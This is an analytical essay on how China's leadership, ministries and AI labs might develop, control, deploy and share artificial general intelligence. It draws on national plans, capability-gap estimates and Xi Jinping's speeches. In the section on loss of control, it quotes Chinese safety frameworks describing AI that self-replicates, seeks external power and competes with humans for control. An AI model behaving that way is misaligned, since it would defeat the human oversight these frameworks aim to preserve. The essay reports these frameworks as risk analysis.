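# What China's leadership, state bodies and AI labs would probably do with artificial general intelligence

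## The question, the actors and the kinds of evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it. Much of the American argument about how fast to go depends on a guess about what China's party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) would do with AGI if a Chinese company had it. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, opens with a passage in which Dario Amodei, who heads the American lab Anthropic, writes that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows. So the guess already shapes policy, although nobody can check it, because the event hasn't happened and the people who would decide may not have made up their minds.

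Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. AGI would give a government something like a very large supply of skilled staff, while superintelligence might give it abilities that no human staff could provide. Superintelligence might also be much harder for the government to control.

Chinese developers tend to define AGI modestly. Labs there describe it as AI "smart enough to do human work", which is close to the definition above, and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Official usage is looser, since the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

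The question needs separate answers for two cases, because a government might share AGI freely in one and hoard it in the other. Arriving first means a Chinese lab builds AGI well before any rival, so for a while Chinese leaders make choices without anyone able to match them. Arriving together means Chinese and foreign labs build it within months of each other, in either order, so Chinese leaders make choices while watching a competitor.

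"What China would do" is also too big a question to answer whole. It breaks into six decisions:

1. Who controls the system: the lab's founders, state shareholders, a ministry, a party commission or the armed forces.
2. Whether its weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, stay secret or go out as open weights that anyone can download and run.
3. How it enters the economy: cheaply and everywhere, or rationed to chosen industries, and how fast it may replace workers.
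4. What the police and the censors do with it.
5. What the armed forces do with it.
6. How China acts towards rivals, which covers pressure and sabotage as well as safety agreements and pauses.

These decisions constrain one another, and early choices about control and release would determine many of the others. Nobody can recall weights after release, so a lab that publishes an AGI's weights gives up exclusive control of it and makes it available to foreign militaries. A system that goes to the Chinese military first will probably never reach foreign customers.

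### Who could decide what

Xi Jinping is general secretary of the party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission. He and the Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen people, could take any of the six decisions themselves. It is less clear whether they would anticipate AGI's arrival. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, presented the case for and against a Chinese race to AGI. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, though that finding is now more than a year old.

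The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body below the Politburo and under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, steers science policy across the ministries. If the leadership wanted a single national AGI project, the commission would be a natural place to run it from.

The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, decides most of what happens to AI in the economy. Its AI+ programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and government. Five of the bodies under the central leadership matter most here:

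- The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment, including where large data centres go.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology funds and guides industry. One of its funding rounds named AGI as a focus, but the projects aimed at data centres of just 1,024 graphics chips, and the ministry listed AGI beside the metaverse and humanoid robots, as ChinaTalk pointed out.
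- The Ministry of Science and Technology supports research programmes.
- The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, and so has a say over whether a model may leave the country. A draft of October 2026 bears on that power.
- The Cyberspace Administration decides which AI services the public may use. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for the regulator's rules and licence.

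The security services include the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Either could become a heavy user of AGI, and a decision to treat a lab's work as a state secret would give them a role inside the lab. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces and answers to the party rather than to the State Council, so a civilian ministry that favoured openness could not bind it.

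The labs have the technology that the other actors would want to control. DeepSeek, the start-up whose cheap models startled investors in early 2025, is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues. They think its valuation rests on an expectation of state support. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM models, and MiniMax is another start-up of the same generation. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies with their own models and revenue. Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in the start-ups. Huawei designs the leading domestic AI chips.

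The actors also include state institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains and tests large models. It may be the most technically able evaluator in China, but Paul Triolo, a contributor to the conference account, saw little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. At least formally, a lab could reach AGI without any state evaluator having examined its model.

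Local governments have their own interests too. They offer start-ups office space, some compute (computing work and the hardware for it) and access to city leaders, and they want equity in return. Firms with plans abroad often resist, because state ownership scares foreign customers. ChinaTalk rightly objected that asking "is China racing to AGI?" treats China as a single actor. Founders who hope to build AGI and officials who want more productive factories can coexist comfortably for years without settling which of them is in charge, but achieving AGI would force them to settle it.

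### How close Chinese labs are

Evaluators usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, counting the time between a Chinese model's release and that of the first American model to reach the same score. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. It found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Every leading model in that period was American.

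Most estimates from 2026 fall in the same range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a lag of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3.

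By other measurements, the two countries are almost level. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a public benchmark on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year.

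Part of the disagreement comes from the units, because a two-point difference can represent a week of progress or half a year, depending on how close the leading models' scores are on that test. It also depends on the kind of test. In late October the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers account for 60% of the weight. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the best open-weight model then fell from three points behind the leader to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its developer had not yet released the weights. Private tests deserve more trust because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

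The launch of Kimi K3 in July shows how quickly people can form impressions of a model before it has been thoroughly tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest American ones in front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate exercise on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. It did finish the network attack once in ten tries, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier testing.

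CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, and its claim in May that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening met some doubt. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap at the time. By late November, the independent figures were more consistent with CAISI's claim. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, and it put the lag at up to nine months. It gave two causes: tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms in other Asian countries, and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

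All these numbers describe released models. AGI would first exist inside a company, and the distance between unreleased systems could be larger or smaller.

The gap in compute is wider than the gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that DeepSeek-V3.1, also released in August 2025, took about 3.6 × 10²⁴, or some 18 times less. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Frontier training in China still depends largely on recent Nvidia hardware that labs reach through partners abroad, and Washington has been closing off that access.

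Huawei is compensating for its weaker chips by linking up to 8,192 of them into one machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with the full system due in the last quarter of 2026. This helps more with training models than with the cost of running them. Chinese contacts thought that usable domestic machines for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which print the finest chip patterns, were about five years away. Qian argues that China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, cannot make up for missing chips and memory.

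On these figures, American and Chinese labs could realistically reach AGI at about the same time, most likely with a Chinese lab second by four to nine months. That may still not happen. The Decoder noted that both American and Chinese developers say their models already speed up their own research. If that effect compounds, a seven-month lag could come to mean a much larger difference in ability.

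China seems unlikely to reach AGI first. That would take a break from the current trend, such as an American pause longer than the US lead, or a training method that needs far less compute. Even then, China would still be short of chips. It could run only a few copies of the AGI, so it would have to ration them and choose early between factories, police and the army.

### Reading intent from words and deeds

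Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country" and should stay under human control, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. A leader who meant to share AGI would say this, but so would one who meant to keep it and wanted rivals to relax in the meantime. Either would lose very little by saying it.

A costly signal is an action that reveals intent because an actor with other aims would not pay its price. The difference fits in one line of probability theory:

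odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if China means to share ÷ chance of it if China means to keep)

In an example with invented numbers, a sharer would have a 95% chance of giving Xi's speech and a keeper a 90% chance. Someone who began at even odds between the two should then raise the probability of a sharer from 50% to about 51% after hearing the speech. If a sharer would have a 60% chance of taking some expensive step and a keeper only 10%, seeing that step should raise the probability from 50% to about 86%.

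Expense alone does not make an action good evidence, though. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The money covers robots, new materials and drones as well as large models, and a government with no interest in AGI might well have spent it. The long wait for Baidu's licence is better evidence. Officials held back one of China's leading companies for months while American rivals were selling to the public, which shows that they put control of information above a quick launch, at least in 2023, when the stakes looked smaller.

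Most of what Chinese contacts now offer the United States would require Beijing to give up little. Alvin Wang Graylin set out the sceptical case that Beijing risks little with each opening, while Washington could lose a lot. He accepted that reading of the motive but still favoured small agreements, for example on shared safety tests, because they would give each side a new way to check on the other. This seems right, since repeated checks could provide evidence of whether each side is keeping its promises.

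Secrecy weakens every inference, including those from actions that require sacrifice. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models and had met large technology firms about limiting foreign access to the best ones. That same month, lab leaders in Shanghai said that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing their model weights. Graylin offered three possible explanations: the labs had not heard yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than it sounded. Outsiders could not tell which was right. They have less evidence about the security services and the Central Military Commission, and can infer little from their silence.

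Another difficulty would remain even with perfect information, because nearly everything on record dates from when China was behind in AI. Giving models away is a sensible strategy for a company with the second-best product, as it wins users whom a closed model would not. Similarly, a country that does not dominate AI has an interest in calling for a world in which no country does. Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection as Graylin, finds this reading too cynical. She traces the commitment to openness to the American sanctions of 2018, before large language models, and expects it to last whatever happens to open weights in particular. Graylin found the labs' openness to be mainly commercial and perhaps less durable than their leaders believe. Both accounts fit the conduct so far, and they imply different behaviour only once openness threatens a Chinese lead.

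Some evidence partly avoids this problem. The party-state already has the upper hand over its own citizens, so its use of AI in policing and censorship shows how it behaves with power that nobody at home can match. China has also led the world in a few older technologies, and the record shows what it did with that advantage. Neither case is a close match for AGI. National plans are of some use as evidence because they direct money and officials' careers, but they list hopes as well as decisions, and Qian warns that foreign readers keep mistaking the hopes for achievements. Military writings also mix hopes with decisions. Researchers can use war games and formal models to explore later stages of a race than the record covers, but the results depend heavily on the aims that the designers assign to the Chinese side.

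## What national plans say about general AI

National plans direct money and careers, so their wording matters, but their wording on general AI is hard to interpret. The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is ambiguous because its first word, *tongyong*, means "for general use", and Chinese writers apply it to any tool that isn't specialised. Chinese uses the same six characters for both AGI and general-purpose AI, which have separate names in English.

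Context usually helps show what a writer means by *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A writer who says it already exists can't mean human-level AI. China Electronics News (2024), an industry newspaper, wrote that the industry had already entered a stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, with large models as its typical product. CCID (2025), a state research institute, used the phrase in a slide deck on the state of the industry and then measured that industry by the world market for large language models. Both plainly meant general-purpose AI. But researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed laboratory, use the same phrase for machines with the core mental abilities of a human, which is much closer to AGI.

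### From a research topic to AI+

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* lists its targets as a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also called for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026), an issue of the newsletter High Capacity, found only that one passing mention. Little money followed, with ChinaTalk putting the government's AI "megaproject" of those years at about $300 million, spread over dozens of research projects.

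*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* in October 2025, makes the fullest case that Beijing wants AGI. It traces the aim to the 2017 plan and to a Politburo study session in October 2018, where Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" (无人区) of AI research. The article acknowledges that Xi never used the term AGI. It is also inconsistent about 2017. One passage quotes the term from the plan, while another states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of it. These early texts show little more than an interest in basic research.

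Top leaders first used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The readout of a Politburo meeting that month stressed developing it and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The Jamestown article doesn't mention this meeting. Sceptics usually cite a commentary that the party newspaper *People's Daily* ran a couple of months later, which contrasted general AI with specialised AI (专用人工智能) and said general AI was in its early stages. ChinaTalk and Chan both take the commentary to mean that the Politburo had general-purpose AI in mind.

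The commentary is weaker evidence than they suggest. In the passage Chan quotes, the writer adds that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能), a term that normally means AI at a human level, and says it can generalise as people do and solve new problems creatively. The writer's example, a system that combines text, images and speech, would fit a good chatbot. The writer may well have confused the two ideas, as many people did in 2023. So we can't conclude from the commentary that the leadership had ruled out AGI, but nothing in it suggests that anyone expected AGI soon.

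By early 2025 the idea of strong AI had at least reached people with access to the leadership. Gao Wen, who heads the state-run Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that February that the field was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers. Two months later Xi held another Politburo study session on AI and told members to get in early and win the advantage (占领先机、赢得优势). He asked for hardware and basic software that China could control itself, and did not mention AGI. The Jamestown article interprets the session as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI because it came soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough, but Xi's remarks are just as consistent with an interest only in chips and factories.

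At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told its units to plan "general large models and industry-specific large models" together (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). Here *tongyong* ("general") describes large models that aren't built for a single industry. The officials were talking about products that Chinese companies already sold, so the meeting doesn't support the article's conclusion that AGI had entered national industrial strategy.

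Ministries are now carrying out the AI+ programme, whose founding text is the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), usually called the AI+ Opinions. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The targets are for more than 70% of users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is meant to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The 2027 and 2030 targets measure the use of devices and agents, so China could meet them with models far short of AGI. Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the text, although the Jamestown article calls its targets "AGI-linked".

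### City and provincial programmes

Local governments have used the phrase "general AI" much more freely. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures for pooling compute, opening up training data and funding research on large models. The measures also included "exploring new paths" to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI from 2023 to 2025 and co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 project teams, some of which could win large subsidies if they set up in the province. In April 2025, Shanghai invited bids for work on "new generation" general AI and divided the work into five branches, including scientific, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

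Most of this looks like ordinary industrial policy under a fashionable name. Chan found that Beijing's measures use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably, and ChinaTalk noted that the details of the local programmes were about health care, city management and self-driving cars. Shanghai's list is harder to explain this way, since several of its branches are long-term research problems with no foreseeable product.

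BIGAI is the clearest case of a public body that pursues AGI in the full sense. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles to found it in September 2020, with backing from the city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology. According to the World Robot Conference brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards AGI", 2026), he set up special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021 and a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tongtong, an AI agent in the form of a little girl, and the city mentioned Tongtong in its annual work report. However, BIGAI follows brain-inspired methods, and the Chinese models that come close to the American frontier are all trained by companies. AGI is therefore unlikely to appear at BIGAI.

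### The Five-Year Plan of 2026

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. Chapter 12 of the National People's Congress's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) encourages work on multimodal models, agents, robots and swarms, but the plan covers general AI in only twelve characters, which encourage "exploring development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

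Specialists disagree about the translation. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the similar phrase from 2017 doesn't count. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo also read the phrase as AGI, while Johanna Costigan read it as general-purpose AI.

The surrounding text supports Triolo's reading. In the next sentence, the drafters call for "general large models" (通用大模型) and specialised industry models to develop side by side. They therefore had a separate name for existing general-purpose systems, and would have little need to explore a path to something already available. The phrase most likely refers to something beyond today's models. It is impossible to tell how far beyond, and the drafters may have left this vague on purpose. Their wording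 is very close to that of the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, which suggests that the national planners adopted a local research aim without making it much more ambitious.

Other passages better indicate how much the planners prioritise general AI. Chapter 8 of the full Chinese text, the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, provides for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a short list of technologies. The list includes chips, machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing, but not AI models. This omission is only moderate evidence against a crash programme for AGI, because an AGI project would need better chips before anything else. The planners also want officials to examine the case for building ultra-large computing clusters (论证建设超大规模智算集群). If Beijing decided to build AGI itself, it would need to pay for such clusters.

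### How much of the case for an AGI drive survives

The three main arguments predate the plan. ChinaTalk's debate, which the sceptic won, took place about a year before it, the Jamestown article came out five months before and Chan's newsletter three weeks before. Chan's description of "missing AGI" in Chinese policy is now slightly too strong, but the Jamestown claim that AGI is central is less accurate. The plan gives officials numerical targets for adoption and a whole chapter on AI+, but it gives AGI only half a sentence, with no date or budget. Costigan pointed out that the government's annual work report, released at the same time, didn't mention AGI. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worthwhile for researchers to pursue but not a task for this year.

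The Jamestown article is more convincing when it argues against treating "applications" and "AGI" as competing goals. Wide use, it says, brings in money, data and political support for frontier research, and better models then find more uses. The 2026 plan similarly asks for "high-value" settings in which companies can both apply models and improve them. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes local projects that expose AI to real-world problems as a route to general AI. ChinaTalk's joke that AI+ means AI plus "literally anything but AGI" therefore overlooks how deployment can help AGI research. But a ministry that only wanted better factory software would also welcome feedback from users, so seeking that feedback doesn't show whether Beijing wants general AI or only better applications.

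The evidence on timing still favours the sceptics. Chan observed that Chinese policy documents give dates for the spread of AI but none for a sudden jump in its abilities, and the Five-Year Plan fits that pattern. A government that expected AGI by 2028 would presumably have prepared its ministries for it in a plan that runs to 2030, though it might have kept the preparations secret. Chan replies that officials and companies use the term "AGI" in public all the time, which would be odd if they were hiding a project.

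The least settled part of the dispute is whether Beijing thinks the first country to reach AGI would win permanently. Chan believes that it doesn't, and that officials see AI as something like electricity or the internet, where the gains go to whoever uses it best over decades. This comparison has some support, since AI+ resembles the 2015 programme "Internet+". But he bases the view that China could always catch up on remarks by two speakers at a conference in Beijing, one of them Tencent's chief AI scientist, and neither speaks for the leadership. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* interprets the official record the opposite way, taking the 2017 plan's aim of a "first mover advantage" (先发优势) to imply a lead that keeps growing because AI could help to build better AI. The phrase is common in industrial policy, so it is weak evidence for that interpretation.

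The 2026 plan has plenty of competitive language, including military metaphors that Chorzempa found, such as storming fortified positions. Its stated goal in AI is the "commanding heights" of industrial application (人工智能产业应用制高点), which supports Chan's view. In August 2026, China Electronics News (2026) still described the core of AI+ as a focus on applications.

If the texts are a fair guide, Chinese leaders would at first see a Chinese AGI as a much better version of a technology they were already spreading through the economy. They would have no doctrine about gaining a lasting lead from it. Their views could change quickly. The Politburo took up the phrase "general AI" within months of ChatGPT's release, and Xi called a study session on AI within months of DeepSeek's success. Plans written before AGI are therefore some evidence of leaders' initial views, but poor evidence of what they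 would believe a year later.

### How AGI would enter the economy

For economic policy the starting point matters more, because officials would already have targets, subsidies and pilot projects in place. The Five-Year Plan breaks AI+ down by field:

- In science, planners want large models made for research, shared datasets, and joint work with quantum technology, the life sciences, new materials and energy.
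- In industry, they want AI in design, testing, production and operations. They single out control of the power grid, energy exploration and forecasts of wind and solar output.
- In agriculture, the uses include breeding and disease control, and in services they include agents for software, finance and transport.
- In public services, they want AI tutors for pupils and diagnostic help for doctors in small local clinics.
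- Government offices are to adopt large models too, but in a "safe, prudent and orderly" way (安全稳妥有序), a caution missing from the passages on industry.

An AGI could take on most of these tasks without any new policy. Ministries would probably push it first into laboratories, factories and the grid, where gains would be large and the political risk small, and adopt it more slowly in their own offices. Provinces would follow because they copy national targets. Chongqing's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, July 2026), repeats the State Council's target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 and adds a target for a local AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan.

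Private companies would probably do most of the work on AGI. Ben Murphy noted in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical approaches, partners and spending in state-funded projects. The state would influence them through subsidies and public contracts. In the same forum, Charles Sun described a finance ministry proposal to favour domestic products by 20% when officials compare bids. He also described subsidies that reportedly halve the power bills of some data centres with Chinese chips, and said Z.ai had adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public contracts in effect require it. A lab that had trained an AGI on Nvidia hardware would face the same pressure to adapt it to Chinese chips before it could sell to a ministry or a state bank.

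A shortage of chips would hold all of this back. So far, planners have responded by trying to make better use of existing chips. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China drew attention to a national network for sending computing jobs to underused data centres, and to new limits on local governments that build unneeded data centres. The plan also provides for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of compute. Officials designed these measures to cut waste, but a government could also use them if it had to ration access to an AGI among thousands of applicants.

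### Jobs and stability

Officials have presented AI mainly as a source of jobs. In the Five-Year Plan they promise to strengthen its "job-creation effect" (就业创造效应), aim to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, and direct robots towards jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. The Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* reported that policymakers and executives played down the risk of job losses at the March session of parliament. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, thought officials put AI adoption ahead of early action on displaced workers.

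Three months later, the State Council showed more concern in its employment plan to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan makes avoiding large-scale unemployment the "bottom line" (底线) and ties employment to the country's lasting stability. Under the plan, officials should be cautious about policies that clearly shrink employment, assess how every major project affects jobs, and improve an early-warning system for job losses from AI. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* called this monitoring a political hedge. Caixin Global's *China's New Jobs Plan Zeros In on AI, Youth Employment* (2026) stressed that planners see the main problem as a mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs, which training can fix.

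AGI would be a different problem, since it could do the jobs that people had retrained for. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has come closer to saying this than the ministries have. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (Cai, 2025), he warned that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and create them later. He wants laws and policies to steer developers away from replacing workers. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* he also called for better welfare and for changes to household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence.

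A provincial governor with AGI would have instructions both to get AI into general use and to prevent mass unemployment, and could follow both for a while. The adoption targets measure how many devices and agents are in use, so employers can meet them without dismissing anyone. State-owned firms would be the easiest to manage, because they are already supposed to keep up their hiring under the employment plan. They would probably use AGI widely but keep more staff than they needed, giving up some of the savings to avoid unrest. Private firms would have stronger reasons to cut staff. The job assessments apply to policies and large projects, so they would not cover a software company that stopped recruiting.

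The employment plan's other remedies would suit AGI, perhaps better than intended. It forecasts many new jobs in domestic service, elderly care, childcare, tourism and catering, where a system that does only mental work can't easily replace people. But the losses would fall on office workers and on graduates who hoped to join them. For these groups, the State Council proposes training, internships and a publicity campaign to say that no occupation is nobler than another. Provinces that can afford it may set up a reserve fund against job losses, but AGI could arrive before the others have one.

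## What leaders and diplomats say about control and sharing

China's planners have described how they want AI to spread at home. They have said much less about who outside China could use a Chinese AGI, or what would make Beijing withhold one. Leaders and diplomats discuss both questions, mostly in general terms. If China led in AGI, keeping a few of their promises would mean giving up some of its advantage.

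### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave a keynote at the World AI Conference for the first time in its nine-year history. The state news agency published it in English as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). Before then, his fullest remarks on AI came from closed Politburo sessions, and outsiders usually saw only summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, pointed out in DigiChina's forum on the speech.

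Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always remain under human control. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) and to prevent abuse. In the Chinese text, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (失控). The English translation weakens this link between speed and safeguards. In both versions he responded to fast progress by calling for better safeguards, and he never suggested slowing down. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

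On sharing, Xi encouraged open source and called AI a product of humanity's collective wisdom. He wanted the United Nations to play an important role and hoped for a global governance framework "at an early date". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This was aimed at American export controls, which he didn't name, but the same objection would apply to a Chinese government that kept an AGI to itself.

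Xi did not mention AGI, superintelligence or military AI, and he named no circumstances in which China would stop developing a model.

### What "loss of control" means

Xi had used similar language six months earlier. On 30 January he spoke to the Politburo about "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robots. In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), he told officials only to "guard against related risks". About four months later, *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, printed the whole speech. In the full text, Xi named the risks as technology running out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and misuse of data, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with them in advance.

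Because the two versions differ, a topic's absence from an official summary does not show that Xi left it out. The difference also suggests that he was sincere. If he spoke these words in January, he spoke them to the Politburo, and they could not have impressed anyone abroad until the end of May. However, editors may have changed the text before printing it, so this is only moderate evidence.

CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) shows Xi already asking for AI laws and risk monitoring in April 2025. In July 2026 he publicly connected loss of control with AI in particular, which Arcesati believes he had not done before.

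It is harder to tell what he meant by "loss of control". Tsinghua University CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing about AI. It distinguished between a system that stops working as its rules or users intend and one that people can no longer manage. A badly behaved customer-service bot would fit the first sense, while an AGI that resists correction would fit both.

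The opposite term, "controllable" (可控), is just as vague. Arcesati pointed out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. So an official who promises controllable AI might mean censorship, protection from hackers, the use of Chinese chips or the ability to shut a system down.

The most detailed official account of the risk comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, which issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. According to China Daily, the framework says that sudden leaps in intelligence cannot be ruled out, with AI "self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power" and competing with humans for control. It recommends human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and "circuit breakers" and "one-click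 control" for extreme situations.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, concluded that the framework's drafters were writing mainly for Chinese regulators rather than for foreigners. The Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. Version 1.0 had also led to a draft system of technical standards within four months. This makes the framework better evidence of what officials believe than a speech to foreign guests. But it is not binding, and it covers nearly 30 risks without ranking them. Sheehan and Singer note that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

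Xi probably borrowed the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" from the regulators, since TC260's framework already sorted risks into inherent, application and secondary ones. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how version 1.0 listed AI that escapes human control as a secondary risk, alongside job losses and students who rely too much on AI. Arcesati thought the phrase might be a clue that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models, but if he borrowed it, it is little evidence of his own fears.

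Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, two months after the speech. Research institutes and companies helped TC260 draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the strongest official language so far, saying that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed human foresight and control. A year earlier, the framework had treated a sudden leap as something that might happen one day.

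A few lines later, the same drafters call innovation and development in AI the "first priority" (第一要务). Their list of dangers is also much broader than most Western readers would expect. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, points out that the drafters count foreign export controls, which can cut off supplies, among the inherent risks of AI. The principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Chinese negotiators could therefore raise American chip controls as part of talks on "AI safety".

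### How far the concern goes

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributed the change in tone to China's progress in AI. When Chinese models lagged, she wrote in the DigiChina forum, decision-makers saw model safety as a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, leaders give safety more prominence. Lu left open whether this is strategic or opportunistic, since a country that sells AI abroad also gains from sounding responsible.

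If Lu is right, China taking the lead would probably increase concern further. That would be encouraging, but it might not slow anyone down. As she noted, China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

At the Shanghai conference, Paul Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin and colleagues report the remark, but the same collection includes a much more sceptical finding. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Graylin concluded that foreign proposals framed around loss of control were unlikely to win support. He expected more from joint work against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for hacking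 or for biological and chemical weapons.

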